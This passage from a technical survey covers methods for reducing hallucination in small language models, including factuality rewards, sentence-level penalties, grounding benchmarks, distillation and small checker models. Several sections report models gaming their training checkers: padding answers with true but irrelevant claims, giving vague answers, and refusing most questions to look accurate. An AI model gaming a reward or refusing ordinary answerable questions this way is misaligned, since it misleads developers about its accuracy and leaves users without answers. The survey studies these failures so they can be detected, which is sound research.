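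With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed an average of about 16 wrong claims and 0.2 correct ones per biography, much like the version in the example that drops only its unsupported claims.

It also refused selectively on short questions. On PopQA, its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while the published figures imply that its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. If it had refused questions at random until its wrong answers fell to 27%, its correct answers would have fallen to about 8%.

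A model can still earn the binary reward with a vague answer, because it contradicts nothing in the stored pages. When Chen and colleagues set too low a penalty for drifting from the original model, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward also doesn't penalize invented details that none of the stored pages mention, which are a particular risk for obscure subjects.

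### Adding a checklist to the reward

In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward completeness directly. Two large models each wrote a checklist of required and optional points for every question, and a third merged the two lists. The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B and a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with several rewards. One counted only whether every sentence in the answer was supported, another counted only coverage of the checklist, and a third gave each half the weight.

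The table shows the results on LongFact, where the models answer from memory. The figures are averages over the two graders.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist covered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 17% | 25% | 23 |
| Support only | 33% | 27% | 20 |
| Half support, half checklist | 19% | 32% | 31 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 39% | 47 |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 22% | 22% | 26 |
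| Support only | 44% | 13% | 15 |
| Half support, half checklist | 38% | 18% | 17 |
| Checklist only | 15% | 33% | 38 |

Rewarding support alone doubled the share of the Llama model's answers that were fully supported but reduced its coverage by about two fifths. The combined reward recovered roughly half of the lost coverage. Qwen lost no coverage under the support-only reward, and the combined reward eliminated nearly all of Qwen's gain in accuracy.

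Qwen's average coverage across the study's four tests fell from 46% to 33%. About 70% of that drop comes from biographies written from memory, where the untrained model covered 39% of the checklist and every trained version covered less than 5%. Even the version trained only to cover the checklist scored that low, so the 39% may be a measurement error. A checklist is clearly useful for detecting thin answers, but the evidence that it can fix them is weaker when the model has to rely on memory.

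### Labelling sentences

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) adjusts supervised fine-tuning at the specific words that state doubtful facts, whereas a grade for the whole answer penalizes its true sentences along with its false ones. *PRISM* gives each sentence in the training responses a risk score between 0 and 1, where 1 means least supported. If a sentence depends on an earlier one with a higher score, *PRISM* raises its score to match. For example, if "She studied in Vienna" has a risk of 0.5, "There she met her co-author" has a risk of at least 0.5.

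For each word that states a fact, PRISM adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty of

λ × risk × (−ln(1 − p))

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the word and λ is 0.1. The penalty is largest when the model is confident about a poorly supported fact. It moves probability from that word to the alternatives, in proportion to how likely the model already considers them.

PRISM applies the penalty only if the word is the model's first choice and would remain so after losing a share of its probability equal to the risk. Suppose "Vienna" has a probability of 0.8, the next most likely word has 0.1 and the risk is 0.5. Halving the probability of "Vienna" leaves 0.4, and the other word rises to 0.1 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.3, so the penalty applies. If the other word started at 0.15, it would rise to 0.45 and overtake "Vienna", so there would be no penalty. The rule is meant to stop the model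 from learning a different, equally unverified city. But words in a sentence with the maximum risk of 1 never receive the penalty, because a word that loses all its probability can't remain the first choice.

Xu and colleagues trained on about 266,000 conversations, from which they had extracted 3.3 million facts. The table gives the average score on three factual tests. Seal is the reject-token method described earlier, and NOVA is the data-filtering method.

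| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Seal | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM's gains over ordinary fine-tuning are between 0.5 and 2.8 points, and the 4-billion-parameter model's gain disappeared at some other values of λ. Some other scores fell, including Qwen3 8B's score on school mathematics, which dropped from 88.0% to 85.7%. One of the three tests checks responses against a supplied text, and the other two use short questions with retrieved passages. None of them scores long answers claim by claim, so PRISM's benefit for biographies and reports is still a conjecture.

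The evidence for FactAlign (2024), which trains on labels for both sentences and whole responses, is more direct. Amatya and colleagues compared its published version of Llama 3 8B with the original model. Supported claims per answer rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. When they used the method to train a smaller Gemma model themselves, without FactAlign's general preference data, that model got worse.

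### Checking the reasoning

Many small models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues (2025) and *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) both suggest that an early mistake in the chain can lead to further ones. This is plausible, but the studies tested whether checking the reasoning during training helps, and neither measured how errors build up from step to step.

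KnowRL gives a correct final answer 2 points. A wrong answer loses 1 point but regains 1/15 of a point for each fact in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports, up to 1 point. Unsupported facts carry no penalty, so a long chain of reasoning with many true statements can regain the full point even if it also contains many false ones.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,798 worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 3,177 questions. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.9% to 4.6%, compared with 4.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Its accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems fell from 16.7% to 13.3%.

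Those SimpleQA figures exclude refusals. Amatya and colleagues tested the published model on 500 of the questions and reproduced the gain, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Refusing that often at random would have left about one correct answer, so two are no real evidence of better judgement about when to refuse.

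The reproduced version of KnowRL also gives a refusal 1 point, using a form of the three-way reward. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model is more than 67% confident. In the reproduction, training runs that skipped the initial fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the published code ended with the model refusing at least 96% of the questions.

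Wang and colleagues compared three versions of a reward that requires every claim to be correct, with small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. The versions checked the model's full reasoning, the model's own summary of that reasoning, or only the final answer. Checking the full reasoning helped on questions with a supplied document but hurt on LongFact, perhaps because the checker counted guesses as false claims even when the model later discarded them. It also took a lot of resources, so the main experiments used only the other two versions.

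The next table gives results for Qwen3 4B on 100 prompts from each set. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test and training | Answers without errors | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: untrained | 5% | 29% | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Final answer checked | 44% | 52% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Summary of reasoning checked | 44% | 76% | 8.0 | 6.1 |
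| LongFact: untrained | 38% | 90% | 22.6 | 20.3 |
| Final answer checked | 75% | 96% | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Summary of reasoning checked | 73% | 97% | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On LongFact, checking the final answer reduced the model's correct claims by almost half, and checking the summary reduced them by 30%. The biographies look better when the summary is checked, but the trained models declined about 30% of those prompts, and an answer with no claims counts as error-free. Refusals make up roughly two thirds of the 44% of biographies counted as error-free. With Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, checking the summary gave fewer error-free biographies than checking the final answer (10% versus 21%), so the benefit of supervising the reasoning is uncertain.

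Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the shortening by rewarding answers that included as many claims as the untrained model's answers. The answers became longer but contained more errors. Refusal also depended on the prompt. After training in which half the prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", it declined none of the unanswerable questions when the test prompts omitted that invitation.

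### When training exploits the checker

A model under training tries many ways of writing, and whatever the checker wrongly rewards becomes more common. FactGRPO (2026) uses a reward based mainly on

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

The factuality score is meant to reward precision, but any true claim raises it, even one that doesn't answer the question. In one of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality despite containing nothing about Suarez. About 36% of the biographies from the method's main run contained true but irrelevant claims. Such claims were about as common in biographies from the other models that wrote at length, including the untrained one.

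Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods, including FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, and compared the results on the same tests. No method clearly beat the untrained model. Apart from FAITH's very short answers, the only significant improvement was 0.017 in F1@K for FactGRPO's biographies, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. They trained each method once, with a small number of added parameters and often for less time than its developers had. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its original training. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the published results, and it didn't include PRISM or the binary reward. It is still a good reason to repeat any such result before relying on it.

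Checkers can also push a model towards short answers by rejecting true claims. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, its mistakes are independent, and the reward requires every claim to pass. An answer with 20 true claims then earns the reward only 36% of the time, while one with five earns it 77% of the time. The model learns to leave out true facts, especially obscure ones for which the search finds little evidence.

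A better checker reduces both problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, which agreed with a panel of stronger graders on 76 to 82% of decisions, with one that agreed on 92%. Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong grader, the reward and the panel's scores rose together.

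To improve a checker, developers must correct it both when it accepts false claims and when it rejects true ones. *EAVer* (2026) trains a checker on 405 cases of the first mistake and 389 of the second, because correcting only the first could teach it to reject every uncertain claim. Developers should score the final model with a different checker from the one used in training, and someone should read a sample of the answers to see whether they still address the question.

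## Keeping answers to a supplied text

A small model's poor memory matters much less when the facts are in the prompt. A user may paste in a contract, or use software that searches a manual and adds the best matches to the question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The model then has to find, combine and restate what the text says, which seems to take far fewer parameters than storing the facts. In the August 2025 results of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Qwen3 4B had a hallucination rate of 2.7% when summarizing short documents, mostly news. The newer Qwen3.5 4B, answering from memory, got about 70% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. AA-Omniscience is a much harder test, so the gap exaggerates the benefit of supplying the facts.

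### True statements that the text does not support

Suppose the supplied text is this short news item, adapted from an example in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025): "Apple's shares hit a record after strong sales abroad beat forecasts, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion." An answer based on it might contain any of these claims.

| Claim | Relation to the text |
|---|---|
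| Apple's shares reached a record. | Supported |
| Apple's shares fell after it missed forecasts. | Contradicted |
| Demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped the shares. | Unsupported, possibly true |
| Apple, which has its headquarters in California, was briefly worth $900 billion. | True, but the text doesn't mention California |

The last claim counts as ungrounded even though few readers would object to it. One reason for such a strict rule is that the checker then needs no outside knowledge. When Vectara, which sells RAG software, launched its *Hallucination Leaderboard* in 2023, it argued that a checker able to judge any statement without a source would probably have to be at least as large as the models it tested. A checker that only compares two texts must handle language well but can be small.

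Under the strict rule, a harmless clarification and an invented sales figure both count as errors. A developer who reads the flagged answers can count the two kinds separately, which matters if most of the errors turn out to be harmless clarifications.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives each model a set of articles and asks for a summary of each. Its checking model, HHEM, compares each summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of all summaries. Each one counts once, whether it has one unsupported detail or ten. AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate differently.

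The original test used 1,000 short documents. The table gives results from two dates. Vectara replaced the checker with a newer version between them, so only results from the same date are comparable.

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | November 2023 | 9.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | November 2023 | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | November 2023 | 5.1% |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 3.0% |
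| Llama 3.1 8B | August 2025 | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | August 2025 | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | August 2025 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | August 2025 | 2.7% |

Larger models were little better at keeping to a supplied text. Llama 2 70B was only half a point better than Llama 2 7B, and in 2025 a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did as well as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

By late 2025, many of the best models scored too similarly for Vectara's test to separate them. Vectara then replaced the test's documents with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a technical manual explaining which pins set a chip's boot mode. The new prompt instructs the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most a fifth of the original's length.

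Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast and cheap model, had the lowest rate in the first results, 3.3%, and a model from IBM's Granite 4 series had a slightly higher one. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Several of the models with high rates reason at length before they answer. They may draw more inferences from the passage, which the prompt forbids, though Vectara did not test that explanation. Longer and more complex articles led to more hallucinations, so a small model's 2.7% on short news stories is weak evidence of how it would handle a long contract.

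Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize. Vectara also publishes an *answer rate*, the share of articles a model summarized, and its ranking of the best 25 models included only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles. A model's hallucination rate can still be misleadingly low if it declines the articles on which it would have hallucinated. For example, if a model would hallucinate on 80 of 1,000 articles but declines 50 of those 80, its answer rate is 95% and its hallucination rate falls from 8% to 30/950, or 3.2%. The original test avoided this problem by scoring only the 831 documents that every model had summarized.

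Copying from the source is a bigger loophole. Vectara acknowledged in 2023 that a program that pasted sentences from the source would score perfectly, and said that the test measures consistency, not the quality of summaries. The new length limit, a fifth of the source, doesn't prevent copying, because the first few sentences of a news story fit easily within it. A developer whose model improves on such a test should check whether its summaries now share more long runs of words with the source.

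Outsiders can't reproduce the test exactly. Vectara keeps the articles private, and the current checker, HHEM-2.3, is a commercial product, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a page about the project by the software agency DEV.co. Developers can run the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, on their own documents, but its scores may differ from the published ones.

### Safe answers that are no use

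FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, penalizes evasive answers. Each of its 1,719 examples has a system instruction, a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and calls for a long answer. Grading has two stages (Google DeepMind, 2024). A quality judge first checks whether the response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, the response is ineligible and fails, however accurate it is. A grounding judge then checks whether the document supports everything in the response.

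Suppose the document is a report comparing three treatments for back pain, and the user asks which had the fewest side effects. The response "The report compares several treatments and discusses their side effects" is fully grounded but doesn't answer the question. Vectara's checker would accept such a sentence in a summary, but FACTS Grounding gives it no credit.

Three models from different companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) act as judges, and the final score averages their verdicts. This limits the influence of any judge that favours its own developer's style.

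Maxim AI's *Ensuring responsible AI* reports that disqualifying ineligible responses lowered scores by only 1 to 5% and changed the ranking slightly. But the models in that comparison had no particular incentive to give evasive answers. Training a small model against a grounding checker creates that incentive, so a developer should calculate the score with and without the disqualifications, both before and after training. If the gap between the two scores widens, the model is probably learning to say less.

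The choice of judge also affects the results. Vectara's researchers found limitations in existing checkers, including their own, and built FaithJudge, a language model that grades with the help of human-annotated examples of hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) uses it for summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. In the July 2025 results of Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 17.0%. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 16.4%, so a model five times as large again had almost no advantage. Both rates are several times those of the small models on the news summaries a month later, but that test used different texts as well as a different judge.

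### Training on a teacher's probabilities

*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested distillation with soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word.

Their example is a sentence that begins "The student did well in". The training text may continue with "physics", but "maths" and "assignments" would fit too. Ordinary fine-tuning treats "physics" as the only right answer and rewards the model for moving its probability towards 100%. Nguyen and colleagues argue that many such lessons make a model overconfident, and that an overconfident model invents details. A teacher that gives "physics" 40% and spreads the rest over the alternatives shows the student how open the choice is. Their training minimizes

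total loss = ordinary loss + α × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities

For a single example, this total is lowest when the student gives each word a probability of

(1 if it is the word in the training text, otherwise 0, + α × teacher's probability) / (1 + α)

If the teacher's probability for "physics" is 40%, the target is 99.4% at α = 0.01, 70% at α = 1 and 45% at α = 10. Training with a very small α is therefore almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

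The argument against training on a single correct next word is more plausible for fine-tuning than for pretraining. In a large training set, the same opening is followed by "physics" in one place and "maths" in another. A model that fits all these examples learns the right spread of probabilities, which is why pretraining produces fairly calibrated models. Fine-tuning data sets are small and most openings occur once, so the model rarely sees the alternatives.

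Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on Dolly, a general set of instructions and responses, and tested them on two sets of news articles. The reference summaries are several sentences long for CNN/Daily Mail and one sentence long for XSUM, which uses BBC articles. Models make more errors on XSUM. Vectara's checker measures *factual consistency*. A classifier measures *factual rate*, based on how much the model attends to the article, compared with its own text, as it writes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (left of each arrow) with the largest α tested for each model. All figures are percentages.

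| Student (teacher) | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (13B) | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (70B) | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (32B) | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and the largest α always gave the best result. This pattern is the best evidence that the effect is real, because the gains are small. When only the learning rate and batch size changed, the consistency of the ordinary fine-tuned models had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.7 points, and two of the six gains are smaller than the standard deviation for the same model and test.

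The factual rate fell in three of the six comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the consistency score responds more to surface similarity between the texts, but that would make the score weaker evidence of a benefit. The comparisons also use ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline, not the original models, so some of the benefit of soft labels may come from preventing damage caused by the fine-tuning data.

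The method takes little compute, about an hour on four large graphics processors per run, and it had little effect on general ability. Llama 3.1 8B lost about a point on two tests of common sense and science at α = 1, while Llama 2 7B improved on three of four tests. A developer who already plans to fine-tune and has a larger model from the same family loses little by trying the method, but shouldn't expect it to solve the problem.

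### Training on the model's own answers

The more common kind of distillation trains the student on text the teacher has written. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) compared it with *self-training*, in which a model trains on its own outputs. Their system answers customers' questions using passages retrieved from a Samsung Smart TV user manual. Training data written by language models reduced hallucination more than data written by crowd workers. More surprisingly, self-training reduced it about as much as training on answers from stronger models such as GPT-4o.

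Lewis and colleagues think the reason is *exposure bias*. During training, the student predicts each word of an answer from the teacher's earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own. If GPT-4o begins an answer in a way the student never would, the student gets little practice at continuing the sentences it will actually write, and a small early mistake can take it further from anything it has practised. A model trained on its own answers doesn't have this mismatch. By this account, GPT-4o wrote better examples but the student learned less from them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

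They support this conjecture with an analysis made after the experiment, so it is less certain than the result. The task may also have favoured self-training. A stronger teacher's main advantage is often that it knows more, which helps little when the manual contains the answer. And a teacher that adds true details from memory would teach the student to add details too. Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues found this harm when closed-book training included unfamiliar facts.

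Soft labels of the kind Nguyen and colleagues used don't remove exposure bias, since the student still trains on text it didn't generate. Self-training also suits companies with private documents, because nothing has to leave their computers. It risks reinforcing the model's errors, but a developer can reduce that risk by checking each answer against its passage and training only on those that pass, provided the checker is good enough.

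### A small model as checker

After training, a checker can also examine each answer before the user sees it. A small model can do this because it only has to compare texts. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) built one with 4 billion parameters. It reasons about a document and a claim, labels the claim as grounded or hallucinated, and justifies the label by citing the relevant part of the document. A person can then verify the label in seconds, which matters in a bank or law firm that has to account for its decisions.

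They made the training data in five steps, which the 2025 version of the paper sets out.

1. Sample 250,000 English web pages and remove unsafe, broken, short and repetitive ones, leaving 86,024.
2. Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each page in one of 18 styles, such as a report or a dialogue, so that the checker doesn't learn only from web prose.
3. Have the same model write one claim per page. Half the claims are grounded, a quarter contradict the page, and a quarter add something that the page doesn't contain.
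4. Have Qwen3 32B and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B each label and explain every claim. Treat the larger model's response as the preferred one, and discard the pair if its label differs from the one intended in step 3. This leaves 83,020 pairs.
5. Show both responses to two other large models, without saying which is preferred, and keep the pair only if both choose it. This leaves 75,360.

Bergeron and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B on these pairs with a form of preference optimization that includes supervised fine-tuning.

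HalluGuard was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven data sets in which people have labelled claims as supported or not. The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of grounded claims that a checker accepts and the share of hallucinated claims that it catches, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. HalluGuard scored 77.1%, compared with 75.9% for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On RAGTruth, the part of the collection closest to ordinary RAG, it scored 84.4%, slightly above the 84.0% of MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker.

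The model had much of this ability before training. In the 2025 version of the paper, HalluGuard scored 75.7%, while the untrained Qwen3 4B scored 73.8% overall and 83.7% on RAGTruth. Training helped most on WiCE and ClaimVerify, where it added 11 and 9 points, but it lowered the score on summaries from CNN by 4 points. A developer could reasonably start with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model and a good prompt.

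Much smaller models failed. Llama 3.2 1B scored 50.3%, no better than chance, and Qwen3 0.6B scored 35.0%, so far below chance that it probably often failed to give a usable label. Checking an answer against a supplied text may take fewer parameters than recalling facts, but the minimum still seems to be somewhere between 1 and 4 billion.

Even hallucination checkers that score well may have been tested on easier cases than those in real use. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* finds a severe shortage of long documents in the benchmarks for these checkers, partly because such documents are so laborious to annotate.

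### Inventing errors to train checkers

A checker needs many examples of hallucinations with known locations, and finding real ones by hand is slow. HalluGuard used a model to write false claims from scratch, but the more common approach is to introduce errors into a correct answer.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, had GPT-4o insert 11 types of error into correct outputs, from contradicting the source to leaving out something it says. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one error type and three examples, and asked for altered versions with the error marked. For each type they used 10,000 source items and generated five candidates per item. GPT-4o then checked every candidate against a list of criteria, such as whether the error was of the requested type and whether the marked words contained it, and passed 82.3% of the candidates.

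Two human annotators then independently judged a sample of 1,240 items that had passed the automatic filter, and only 66% met every requirement. Many of the rejected items may still have contained an error, but of another type or with the wrong words marked, and the annotators repaired about 300 of them for the test set. If the sample is typical, about a third of the roughly 90,000 synthetic errors had some defect that the filter missed. The filter model came from the same family as the model that generated the errors. The annotators agreed with each other on only 81% of the items, so no filter could have matched both of them perfectly.

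The larger of the resulting checkers, which has 14 billion parameters, was right in 89% of the test cases about whether an output contained a hallucination. It did badly on factual errors that no supplied text would reveal, with F1 scores of 36 for wrongly recalled facts and 27 for wrong inferences about facts, and it often labelled outputs with these errors as free of hallucination. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of background knowledge. A small checker is therefore far better suited to RAG than to closed-book answers.

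A model can also learn to correct inserted errors if its training data includes the original wording. *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) altered answers about company accounts. In one, it changed the due date of some bonds from September 2018 to August 2008 and added a sentence claiming that the proceeds had paid for confidential environmental projects. The model had to restore the date and mark the sentence as unverifiable. The table shows how well the model detected whether a passage contained errors, and how well the source supported the passage after editing. The editing scores are averages across three graders.

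| Model | Detection (F1) | Support after editing |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | 78 | 41 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B), trained | 88 | 74 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 90 | 75 |
| Phi-4 (14B), trained | 98 | 87 |
| OpenAI's o3, untrained | 90 | 92 |

The two 4-billion-parameter models detected errors about as well as o3 but were much worse at correcting them, so a small checker should probably delete or flag a doubtful claim rather than rewrite it. The detection scores also overstate the trained models' ability, because they were trained on errors inserted in the same way as those in the test. The mistakes that models make on their own are subtler, such as dropping "up to" from "up to 30%". Any checker trained on synthetic errors should therefore be tested on a few hundred real errors from the model it will check.

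### What a checker does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a small model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain an unsupported claim, and the software withholds every answer a checker flags. Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can produce different results because their two error rates can differ. The table shows three checkers with a balanced accuracy of 77.1%.

| Checker | Bad answers caught | Good answers withheld | Answers shown | Bad answers among those shown |
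|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: catches 77.1%, wrongly flags 22.9% | 77 | 206 | 717 | 23 (3.2%) |
| Lenient: catches 59.2%, wrongly flags 5% | 59 | 45 | 896 | 41 (4.6%) |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 40.8% | 95 | 367 | 538 | 5 (0.9%) |

All three checkers lower the rate of bad answers below 10%, where withholding answers at random would leave it, so they do separate good answers from bad ones. They also all reduce coverage. The even checker removes 206 good answers along with 77 bad ones, and the strict one catches 18 more bad answers but withholds nearly half of all answers. Most checkers produce a score, and moving the cut-off gives results similar to those in another row.

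The better the model is, the more good answers the checker withholds for each bad one it catches. If only 30 of the 1,000 answers are bad, the even checker catches 23 of them and withholds 222 good ones. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 3% to 0.9%, but nine out of ten withheld answers were good.

In these figures, each answer counts as a single claim, but HalluGuard checks claims one at a time. If it had a 22.9% chance of wrongly flagging each grounded claim, independently of the others, an answer with five grounded claims would pass intact only 27% of the time. For longer answers, software should remove or mark only the flagged sentences.

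The software can also have the model try again whenever the checker rejects an answer. If every attempt has the same 10% chance of being bad, repeating until one passes gives the same 3.2% error rate as the even checker in the table, and every user gets an answer. This assumption fails when the passage doesn't contain the answer, because any answer the model gives is then invented. Each invented answer has a 22.9% chance of passing the checker, so the chance that at least one of five passes is 73%. The software should allow one or two retries at most and then decline.

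### Missing evidence

In RAG systems, the retrieved text often doesn't answer the question. For example, a customer asks how to pair a Bluetooth speaker with a television, and the search returns the manual's pages on HDMI cables. The manual may not cover Bluetooth, or the search may have missed the page that does. The model receives the same text in both cases, and a small model may fill the gap with a plausible menu path from another brand.

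Lewis and colleagues trained their system to give what they call contextualized "I don't know" responses in such cases, and report that it then handled unanswerable questions and failed searches better. For the speaker question, such a response might explain that the retrieved pages cover HDMI connections but not Bluetooth. This gives the user more information than a bare refusal and can trigger another search. The response should refer specifically to the retrieved pages, because the model has no access to the rest of the manual.

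A developer can make training examples that teach a model to keep to a supplied text with little effort. Each question is paired once with the passage that answers it and the correct answer, and once with a different passage from the same document and a refusal that describes what is missing. Because every question appears with both an answer and a refusal, the model has to use the passage to determine whether to answer. The same pairs make a good test. The refusal rate on questions without the right passage measures the model's caution, and the refusal rate on questions with the right passage measures over-refusal.

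The software may need to handle refusals such as "the pages don't mention Bluetooth" separately from other answers. A checker that looks for a sentence to support each claim could flag this one, because the pages wouldn't include a sentence saying that Bluetooth isn't covered.

### Conflicts with memory

A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. The news item about Apple gives the company's value as $900 billion, but a model trained on later text has probably seen much higher figures and might use one of those instead. Vectara's prompt tells the model not to use its internal knowledge. It is hard to tell from ordinary articles whether a model follows this instruction, because they usually agree with what it learned in training, so an answer drawn from training looks grounded in the article.

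A developer can test whether a model answers from a supplied passage or from memory by altering the passage. The developer first finds facts that the model answers correctly without any text, then changes them in the passage, for instance by moving a famous battle from 1815 to 1823, and asks the same questions again. A model that still answers 1815 is relying on memory. A small model stores fewer facts, so its memory probably conflicts with the passage less often, but the facts it does hold are mostly those its training text repeated often, and these may be the hardest to override. The test should therefore include both well-known and obscure facts.

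A model should follow the supplied text when it writes a summary or answers a question about a company's own rules, but it will then repeat the text's mistakes. If a leaflet misprints a dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, an answer of 50 mg is fully grounded, and every checker described above should approve it. The answer should therefore attribute the figure to the leaflet, so that the reader knows where to look if it seems wrong.

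## Testing whether a model errs less or only refuses more

MiniCPM5-1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 1%. The Chinese lab OpenBMB released the 1.08-billion-parameter model in May 2026. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would prefer it to every large commercial model.

### What a 1% hallucination rate can hide

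MiniCPM5-1B had a net score of −1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis attributed the difference to MiniCPM5-1B declining to answer the vast majority of the questions, and described this as more honest.

The two published figures are rounded, but together they limit how many questions the model can have answered correctly. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% is below 1.5%, and a net score that rounds to −1 is no higher than −0.5. If *c* and *i* are the correct and incorrect answers as percentages of all questions, then

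i ≤ 0.015 × (100 − c)

c ≤ i − 0.5

Substituting the first line into the second gives a maximum *c* of about 1%. Out of 6,000 questions, the model gave at most about 59 correct answers and 89 wrong ones. (This assumes that both figures describe the same graded answers. The net score dates from May and the hallucination rate from a later leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis changed its grader in August.)

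The result is hard to check because Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* lists seven benchmark results, all for the model's reasoning mode and none from AA-Omniscience. But the same arithmetic gives the net score that Artificial Analysis published for the larger MiniCPM5-2B, whose accuracy is public. An accuracy of 8% and a hallucination rate of 22% imply wrong answers to 20% of the questions and a net score of −12.

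We can't tell from MiniCPM5-1B's figures whether it chose which questions to answer better than chance. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89, so it can have answered at most 5.5% of the questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy answered one question in 70, picked at random, it would have a hallucination rate of about 1.4% and a net score of about −1.3, which round to MiniCPM5-1B's figures. The same figures also fit a model with 59 correct answers and 89 wrong ones. That model would be right on 40% of the questions it attempted, which would be impressive selection for its size.

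A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked whether the ranking was a mistake. OpenBMB replied that many of the questions are too hard for a model of this size, which can get a high non-hallucination rate by refusing often. For this reason, OpenBMB had left the result out of the model's description, and it advised reading the rate alongside the answer rate, accuracy and other benchmarks.

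### How OpenBMB trained it

After pretraining, OpenBMB fine-tuned the model on 400 billion tokens of example responses. Half the tokens came from responses with long reasoning, and the other half came from a mix of responses with and without it. OpenBMB then used reinforcement learning to train separate teacher models for mathematics, code, writing, closed-book questions and related areas. The training data included TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions for answering without documents. Finally, OpenBMB distilled all the teachers into the release model.

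This last step is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own response and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. At each position, the training penalizes

Σ p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher))

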